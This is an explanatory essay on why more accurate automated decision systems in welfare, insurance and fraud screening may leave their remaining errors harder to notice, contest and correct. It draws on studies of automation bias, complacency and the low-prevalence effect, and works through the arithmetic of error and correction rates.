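# Why higher AI accuracy can make errors harder to contest and correct

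## What the claim says

Public agencies, insurers and banks use automated systems to decide who receives money or to flag payments for staff to review. Most work on improving these systems aims to reduce mistakes, but several writers argue that when a system rarely makes mistakes, a person affected by one may have more trouble getting it noticed, believed and corrected. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) use the term "accuracy paradox" for a related idea about chatbots and other generative AI. They argue that a model that is right more often seems more authoritative and attracts blind trust, which weakens the checks on its remaining mistakes. Their argument rests on concepts and regulations, not measurements, so it gives the worry only limited support.

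A fraud-detection system might wrongly flag a woman on a means-tested benefit because her file contains the payslips of a stranger with the same name. If most of the system's flags are wrong, the caseworker has already dismissed a dozen that week, so he checks the payslips, sees the wrong address and closes the case. If he misses the error, she can complain, and the office will have received many similar complaints. If the system's flags are nearly always right, she is much less likely to be wrongly flagged. But if she is, the caseworker hasn't seen a bad flag for months and spends only a minute on her file. She explains that the money was someone else's, but a guilty claimant might say the same, and there aren't many similar complaints to support hers.

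A poor system makes so many errors that they are hard to overlook. One example is the first version of a tool at New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays injured people who cannot work. ACC uses a language model to scan the files of people with sprains, strains and similar injuries and flag claims that it might suspend. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reports that staff in the trial found roughly 80% of the first version's flags were false positives, and that ACC rewrote the selection criteria and the prompts.

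### Errors, corrections and what remains

The error rate is the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, and accuracy is one minus that rate. The correction rate is the share of those errors that someone finds and corrects. An uncorrected error is a wrong decision that still stands after all review and appeal.

Two equally accurate AI systems can differ greatly in whether people get a chance to correct their errors. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) compares a system that is right 91% of the time and flags none of its errors with one that is equally accurate but flags every error before it takes effect. In the paper's tests, which included appeals over refused medical treatment, two standard designs for AI agents issued five and six wrong determinations without warning. The paper's own design issued none without warning, because it sent the cases it got wrong to a person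 first.

An error can be corrected in three ways. A reviewer (a person who checks the system's output before or after it takes effect) may catch it. The person affected may contest it. The institution may find it by auditing its own decisions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, and agencies cite it when they introduce new AI tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). New Zealand's welfare ministry may go further. According to Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026), Parliament rushed through a law in May 2026 that widened the ministry's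 power to let automated systems make benefit decisions themselves, with "appropriate safeguards", and officials defended the practice as a "no-brainer". When nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, finding errors depends more on complaints and audits.

People can complain only about errors they can see. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that staff entering or transferring data can mistakenly add a namesake's records to someone's file, and the person affected typically knows only the details she supplied herself. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people with more money and standing are more likely to appeal, so the errors found on appeal are not a representative sample. He would rather rely on mandatory audits.

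Each route acts on the errors the others have missed. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors, complaints undo a fifth of those the reviewers miss, and nobody audits. Of every 100 errors, reviewers correct 50 and complaints correct 10, so the correction rate is 60%. If reviewers stop checking and complaints still undo a fifth of the errors that get through, the rate drops to 20%. An audit that caught half of the remaining 80 errors would bring it back to 60%. The overall correction rate therefore does not necessarily fall when reviewers check less.

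The number of people left with a wrong decision then follows from bookkeeping:

uncorrected errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − correction rate)

Factory inspectors use the same relation. According to a standard from ASTM, an American standards body, the average percentage of defective goods leaving inspection depends on the percentage that came in and the proportion of defective goods that inspection removes.

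### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The table gives two invented cases in which a better system cuts the error rate across a million decisions from 5% to 1%. The cases differ in how well correction worked under the old system and how much it declined under the new one.

| Case | Error rate | Errors | Correction rate | Uncorrected errors | Chance that an error stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
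| A, old system | 5% | 50,000 | 60% | 20,000 | 40% |
| A, new system | 1% | 10,000 | 20% | 8,000 | 80% |
| B, old system | 5% | 50,000 | 90% | 5,000 | 10% |
| B, new system | 1% | 10,000 | 40% | 6,000 | 60% |

In case A, the new system leaves 12,000 fewer people with a wrong decision, but it also doubles the chance that a wrong decision goes uncorrected, from 40% to 80%. Someone who does not yet know whether her decision will be wrong should prefer the new system, because her chance of ending up with an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 0.8%. But someone who has already received a wrong decision would have had a better chance of getting it corrected under the old system.

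Case A illustrates the weaker claim, that a smaller share of errors gets corrected as the error rate falls. Case B illustrates the stronger claim, that the total number of uncorrected errors rises. The system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the checks go from good to mediocre, and uncorrected errors rise from 5,000 to 6,000.

The stronger claim is much harder to satisfy. If the number of decisions stays the same, total uncorrected errors rise only if the share of errors left uncorrected grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the error rate falls to a fifth, that share must grow more than fivefold. Because it cannot exceed 100%, it must have started below 20%, so more than 80% of errors must previously have been corrected. An agency that used to correct half its errors could not end up with more uncorrected ones after such an improvement, even if it abolished review and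 appeal. If the error rate halves, the old correction rate need only have been above 50%.

Manufacturing shows that what the stronger claim describes can happen. Under a common inspection scheme, an inspector tests a sample from each shipment, passes the shipment if the sample looks good, and otherwise has every item checked and the defective ones replaced. CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling Pareto* (2019) explains that outgoing quality is then worst for shipments of middling quality, because inspectors reject the really bad ones and clean them up completely. Minitab's *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?* gives the example of 52 pens sampled from a shipment of 5,000. If 1.5% of the pens are defective, 1.42% of outgoing pens are defective on average, so inspection makes almost no difference. That figure fits a rule of passing any shipment with at most two bad pens in the sample.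 Under the same rule, a shipment with 10% defective pens would pass only about one time in ten, and the average outgoing share would be just under 1%, lower than for the better shipment. The inspectors are equally careful in both cases, but the better shipment rarely triggers a full check. A welfare agency might behave similarly if a scandalous error rate led it to recheck everybody and a modest one did not.

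The total can also rise because more decisions are made. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency whose better screening halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. This is a real danger of easy automation, but it would occur even if every wronged person had the same chance of a remedy as before.

### What "99% accurate" means for someone with a flag

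A fraud detector that is 99% accurate can still be wrong about half the claims it flags, though a reader may take the figure to mean that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a fraudster. If 1% of a million claims, or 10,000, are fraudulent, and the system correctly classifies 99% of the fraudulent claims and 99% of the honest ones, it flags 9,900 fraudulent claims. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 honest ones, which is another 9,900.

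The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, depends on how common fraud is as well as how good the system is. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions put benefit fraud at 2.2% in October 2026, in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). (In the same answer, the department denied using AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.) If 2.2% of claims were fraudulent, about 69% of the flags from the system just described would be right.

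Accuracy also does not show who bears the errors. Of the 10,000 errors in the example, 9,900 are honest claims wrongly flagged as fraud and 100 are frauds the system missed. A system that flagged nobody would also be 99% accurate, but all 10,000 of its errors would be missed frauds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the standard calculation of accuracy includes both false positives and false negatives, though they may affect the quality of decisions differently.

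If 1% of claims are fraudulent and a system classifies 99% of claims correctly, about half of its flags will be wrong. A reviewer checking those flags would throw out every second one and have little excuse for complacency. The caseworker who has not seen a wrong flag for months is therefore probably using a much more accurate system. For 99% of flags to be right, the system would have to classify 99.99% of claims correctly. A manager or judge who sees only the headline accuracy figure may treat each flag as close to certain, even when it has only a 50% chance of being right.

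Outside textbook examples, even the share of flags that are right can be hard to establish. Walton (2026) reports in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* that ACC's tool had flagged about 2,100 claims by December 2026, and that half of them led to no change. The other half included both suspensions and changes in the claimant's favour, and ACC's deputy chief executive could not say how many of each there were. Bradley reports that in the trial clinical advisers recommended suspension for 23.5% of claims reviewed with the tool, against about 15% of those reviewed manually. That increase could have occurred because the tool was better at finding ineligible claims or because advisers deferred to it. ACC told staff who referred a claim to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", though the pre-written question for the adviser was more open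 and asked whether the clinical information supported the view that the covered injury caused the person's symptoms. Without an independent check of the same files, nobody can tell how much of the increase is error.

### Accuracy as the best protection

The obvious reply is that the surest way to protect people from wrong decisions is to make fewer of them. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out several versions of this view before arguing against it. The bioethicist Alex John London holds that where medicine lacks a causal understanding of disease, ranking explanation above accuracy can harm patients whose illnesses go undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may trust the output of a process that meets a demanding standard of reliability, even if nobody can explain it. These arguments rest on the familiar idea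 that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, as a fair trial does. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) adds that algorithms generally outperform people, but that people often prefer human judgment anyway.

Judged by totals, this view is entirely right about case A. Better software may also raise the correction rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a tool that looks for mistakes in American food benefits. Its main scenario assumes that the tool flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so the flags alone lead to 64% of detectable errors being fixed. These rates are assumptions, but nothing in the arithmetic requires the correction rate to fall as AI improves.

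Buijsman argues, on the accuracy view's own terms, that a system's accuracy alone does not determine how many final decisions are right, because people and institutions stand between its output and the decision. Huq, who broadly favors machine decisions, leaves room for the same objection. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes a passage in which he sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are irremediable in a way that the human ones are not.

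Four premises, if true, would give a reason to think that higher AI accuracy can make errors harder to contest and correct. One is that reviewers check a reliable system less, out of habit, out of deference to its output, or because checking seldom finds an error. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

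Another is that rare errors are harder to find, even for a reviewer who is trying. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they may also lose the skill to recognise errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models staff who learn from the system's failures and forget in between. If they learn and forget at equal rates, they must work 95% of cases themselves to keep their skill steady when the AI fails 5% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1%. The exact shares depend on the assumed rates, but a more reliable system always gives people fewer failures to learn from.

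The third premise is that the better a system's record, the less likely any given complaint against it looks to be true, so an official who reasons from the record may dismiss true complaints along with false ones. The last premise is that institutions such as courts and agencies presume the system works, which leaves the person with the complaint to prove otherwise.

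## Why people check reliable systems less

A caseworker can let a wrong fraud flag through because he reads the file but defers to the computer, or because he barely opens the file. The first failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes both forms. A caseworker makes an error of commission if he stops a payment even though the payslips show a stranger's address, and an error of omission if he overlooks an underpayment because the software raised no alert.

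The second failure is complacency, or checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. Checking less can be reasonable. If a system's error rate falls from one case in ten to one in a thousand, an office has good reason to move some of its reviewers to other work. According to Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, some researchers would judge people against an optimal rate of checking, but experiments have often measured only the failures that people missed or noticed too slowly. Those measurements can show that people checked less, but not whether the reduction was excessive.

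People also make the opposite mistake, called disuse, when they override or ignore a system that is right more often than they are. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

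### Attention and incentives

One explanation for reduced checking is that people attend to whatever needs work. Someone who supervises a machine usually has other tasks, and a ringing phone or a queue of new claims is harder to ignore than software that nearly always works. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed a machine's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. Researchers twice tried to fix this by moving the automated task to the center of the screen, but neither attempt worked. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention a central role in automation bias, which it treats as overlapping with complacency.

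The other explanation is that checking takes effort and helps only when the system is wrong. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. An AI scores each job applicant, and a reviewer uses the score to estimate how likely the applicant is to be good. He can follow the AI without effort or make his own check, which takes effort but always reveals the truth. He checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong about this applicant, multiplied by the value to him of a correct decision, outweighs the effort. A more precise AI produces fewer doubtful scores, so he checks fewer applicants. Dell'Acqua shows that as the AI improves, final decisions can get worse before they get better again.

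The table applies this model to a case where half the applicants are good and a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

| Error rate of the AI alone | Applicants the reviewer checks | AI errors corrected | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 6.3% | 20% | 82% | 1.1% |
| 1.6% | 5% | 77% | 0.4% |

With these numbers, the correction rate falls at every step, so the weaker claim holds throughout. The stronger claim holds only while the AI is still fairly poor, because the share of wrong final decisions rises at the first step, when the AI's error rate halves from 25% to 12.5%, and then falls.

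The reviewer in the model checks exactly as much as serves his own interests. Checking takes his effort, but someone else may bear most of the harm from a mistake. An applicant who loses a job, or a claimant who loses her rent money, would want him to check much more.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The founding experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while also catching any malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures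 than those whose automation varied.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review of similar experiments and infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison was between constant and variable reliability, not high and low. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 report to the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the 1993 experiments. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred, and the automated routine caught 14 at the high reliability level and nine at the low level. People with variable automation were soon catching more than 80% of what it missed, while those with constant automation stayed far below that. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between people with constantly high and constantly low reliability. But the experiment had only 24 participants, spread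 over four patterns of reliability, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the reliability level.

In the 1993 experiments, the effect also disappeared when monitoring was people's only task, and they detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. This fits the attention account well and suggests that an agency could help its reviewers more by removing their other work than by telling them to be careful.

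Later work gives better evidence that the level of reliability matters. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring got worse, and at realistic levels of reliability the participants monitored very poorly. Monitoring was also worse on more complex displays and declined as participants gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that seems to cover the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in automation monitored worse overall.

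Less checking may not explain the whole decline, since rare failures are also harder to spot. Still, the decline with experience is a problem for offices that rely on experienced staff to catch errors.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on a task closer to deciding whether a claim is honest than to watching a display for faults. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The CVs described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

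Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was correct about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone practiced on the first 12 CVs, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

Recruiters working without AI took about 20 seconds per CV. Those using an AI that was 75% accurate took about ten seconds longer, while those using one that was 85% accurate took about as long as those without AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the more accurate AI were "falling asleep at the wheel", and that firms may sometimes make better decisions with less accurate AI.

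The accuracy figures give this conclusion much less support than the timings do.

| Recruiter's AI | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% |

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters' raw accuracy was about the same with no AI, the 75% AI and the 85% AI. The one-point gap between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, and that result was borderline statistically significant. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in the popular book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but the table does not support it.

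Collins's main objection is that the 85%-accurate AI, working alone, would have outscored the recruiters who used it by more than ten points and matched even the recruiters who had a perfect AI. Collins would therefore take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and told the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The percentages changed too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the wording and the numbers. Collins expects that the result for people's accuracy would not replicate, but he is more hopeful about the results for time and effort. The experiment is decent evidence that people look less closely when they hear that a system is better,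 but weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result.

### After a visible failure

A reviewer's alertness may depend more on what a system did most recently than on its overall record. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without much thought. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Another became alert again when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

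The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a test in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the test but contained a silent defect. For example, one program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a member's bill. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

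Participants went beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own work. To expose the billing fault, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. Participants ran a targeted check that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but didn't recognize it. An agency that records only whether a person reviewed a decision would have counted nearly all of these cases as reviewed.

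The agent was very unreliable, with wrong code in four of six tasks, so the experiment can't show that reliability makes people check less. But it suggests that alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the pattern holds in a larger study, people reviewing a system that visibly fails once in a hundred cases would rarely be alert, which is one argument for planting known errors in their queues.

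The effect of feedback seems to have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers told participants how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were better at choosing what to check in the second round, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Outside the laboratory, people who supervise AI agents get little feedback of this kind and many requests for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention. They also cite evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

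### Deferring with the evidence in view

People who look at the evidence don't always use it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at ten patients' vital signs and lab results and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their judgments by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most misleading, their performance got more than 100% worse, even though the patient's data were on the same screen. In some cases the AI also marked relevant data that didn't support its prediction, but this made little difference.

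Morey and his colleagues compared good and bad predictions, not systems with good and bad records. Their experiment shows how much damage a wrong output can do when people trust it, but it doesn't show whether people would have resisted it more if the AI had been wrong more often.

Kahn and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of a good record. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. In a comparison group of 702 young people from the general public, the description of the testing made almost no difference.

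Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A tested system probably does deserve more trust in ordinary life, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets deferred more to an adviser that was no more accurate. A claimant disputing a wrong decision may face the same deference to software when an agency describes it as thoroughly tested.

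### Overriding systems that are right

Other experiments, however, seem to show people relying too little on reliable systems. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their performance with the aid was always worse than the best possible use of it would have allowed, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable. The paper suggests that people don't increase their reliance enough as an aid improves.

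The same thing happened in a task that resembles benefit review. Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with software that highlighted important information. They told one group that the software was 100% reliable, another 90% and another 80%, and told a fourth group nothing about its reliability. Only the 100% group systematically followed the software. Its members took half as long as they had alone, and their median score was 100%. In the other groups, people using the software were right less often than its reliability would have allowed. The exact results are uncertain because each group had only about nine people, but the gap between the 100% and 90% groups is striking. Reviewers who know that a system is sometimes wrong may fall back on their own judgment, even if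 it is worse.

People can check a more accurate AI less and still underuse it. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study followed the AI 53% of the time when it was 75% accurate, 74% when it was 85% accurate, and 85% when it was perfect. Even those with the perfect AI wrongly overruled it in about one case in seven.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters corrected. In every 100 decisions, recruiters with the 85% AI overrode about 26 recommendations and ended up with about 74 correct decisions. This implies that they reversed about 8 of the AI's 15 mistakes and about 18 of its correct recommendations. For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives about 24 of its 25 mistakes and 23 correct recommendations. People who were right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught 24 of 25 mistakes, so the exact numbers are unreliable. If they are even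 roughly right, recruiters with the better AI let more of its mistakes through (about 7 in every 100 decisions, against about 1) and also overrode many of its correct recommendations.

The kind of work may partly determine which problem dominates. In the flight simulator, people accepted the automation's performance by doing nothing, and had to notice a fault before they could act. A recruiter or fraud examiner has to give an answer in every case, and often has his own opinion. When people see the AI's decision may also matter. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own. The cadets, who had to answer first, rarely changed their minds. By this reasoning, an office that shows the caseworker a flag and an "approve" button encourages complacency. If he assesses the file before seeing the flag, he is more likely to notice a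 wrong flag, but also to reject a correct one.

### Reviewers who add mistakes

Complacency is a reason to make reviewers check more, but extra checking can do harm because reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, a form of disuse. The formula for uncorrected errors does not count these new mistakes. They also cannot occur in Dell'Acqua's model, where a check always reveals the truth, so a reviewer who checks more because he underrates the AI makes better decisions.

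Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the system gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong, he fixes 500 errors and adds 90, leaving 590. If a better system gets only 100 wrong, he fixes 50 and adds 99, so the total rises to 149. His skill hasn't changed, but he now adds more errors than he fixes, and an agency that looked only at overall accuracy would be right to stop using him.

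But when the better system got someone's case wrong, this reviewer had an even chance of correcting the mistake. Without him, that person has to find the mistake herself and persuade someone to believe her.

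## Why rarer errors are harder to find

Even a reviewer who opens every file and means to check it properly can miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew wide attention to it. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. The targets in most of these experiments are tumors, weapons or letters on a screen. For someone reviewing an automated system, the targets are its mistakes, which become rarer as the system improves.

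Experts at work also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases screened in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same set in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

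These figures support the weaker claim but not the stronger one. In 1,000 cases, missing 12% of 500 cancers leaves 60 undetected, while missing 30% of 10 cancers leaves three. Fewer cancers were missed in total because the share missed rose only 2.5-fold while cancers became 50 times rarer.

People are much worse at finding extremely rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The share missed was therefore about nine times as high for the rarest items. If those items were less than nine times rarer than the others, players would have missed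 more of them in total, as the stronger claim requires. But both groups cover wide ranges of frequency, so we can't tell from these figures whether that happened.

A system's errors also come in many kinds, each rarer than errors as a whole. If 1% of fraud flags are wrong, and 1 in 20 of those wrong flags comes from using the payslips of someone else with the same name, a caseworker will see that mistake on average once in 2,000 flagged files.

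### Why people miss rare targets

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from everything else, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. A caseworker who rarely sees errors might notice the odd address on a payslip and decide it is probably nothing. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and the average shift is overestimated.

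The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Few reviewers learn immediately whether they were right, so the problem may be smaller in offices than in laboratory results. Feedback did help programmers checking an AI agent's code, but that agent got four out of six tasks wrong, so the programmers would have learned from the feedback to expect errors.

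However, the effect can appear even without feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a T among Ls without being told whether their answers were right. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when 10% of displays contained one than when half did, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Haste may also matter. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their answers. An office could easily do the same by letting caseworkers reopen a file they have just approved.

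### What reduced the misses

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested other remedies on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. In the field experiment, 290 users looked for cancerous "blasts" among pictures of white blood cells. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabeled pictures. The app mixed in pictures with known answers and told users the correct answer after each of these. Blasts appeared in 20% of the known pictures for some users and in 50% for others.

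Users who got the 20% mix missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the unlabeled pictures. Users who got the 50% mix saw the same unlabeled pictures but missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms. The frequency with which people see a target therefore affects how often they miss it, and an organization can change that frequency without making its system worse.

Epping and colleagues also asked some users for a probability instead of a yes or no. With the 20% mix, pooling nine yes-or-no answers for each picture missed 28% of blasts, while averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. The best result came from using the known pictures to correct the probabilities statistically, first for each user and then for the group, because the group averages were still too low after the first correction. This cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other pictures. Correcting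 only the individual users' answers raised the misses to about 60%.

Adding more reviewers is a less dependable remedy. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed earlier laboratory data in which 10% of the pictures showed blasts. The average student missed 51% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students did even worse. Voting cancels out mistakes when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, but here most people made the same mistake. Two caseworkers who both expect a flag to be right may likewise both let a wrong one through.

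Planting known errors among the real cases works better, but it has limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms, whether all or only half of the added displays contained a T. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the added displays helped mainly with the kind that the researchers planted more often. An office that plants only wrong addresses may train its staff to find mainly wrong addresses. False alarms, which in a benefits office mean overturning correct decisions, are also a risk. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in an earlier experiment.

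Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed to remove the effect. Researchers had made people wait before answering, split the display in two, and shown people which areas they had not yet looked at.

### How much a rational reviewer would check

Now suppose a reviewer never gets bored, knows the system's true error rate and gives the harm to a claimant its full weight. He will still catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows this with a model based on search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The model uses five quantities:

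- q is the system's error rate.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking each case.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once he has found it.
- c is the cost, in minutes, of dealing with an error that gets past him, whoever bears it.

If he searches steadily with no idea where the error might be, his chance of finding it within V minutes is

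1 − exp(−V/κ)

When κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%, so each extra minute finds less than the one before. Every error he finds saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes on average, and if that is less than one minute, he shouldn't start. This gives the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would catch:

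break-even error rate = κ/(c − R)

If the system's error rate, q, is above the break-even rate, he should check until another minute of work would save only a minute, which happens after κ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate) minutes. By then, the share of all cases that still contain an error has fallen to the break-even rate, whatever q was.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to sort out. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows what the reviewer does with systems of different quality.

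| Error rate | Minutes of checking per case | Errors caught | Uncorrected errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 85 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The weaker claim holds here even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased, so a falling correction rate does not by itself show that an office has become careless. The stronger claim fails, because the number of uncorrected errors stays level and then drops as accuracy rises. But when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the only benefit is shorter checks, and just as many people end up with a wrong decision. That number drops only once the system is accurate enough for the reviewer to stop checking, and then nobody is looking for the errors that remain.

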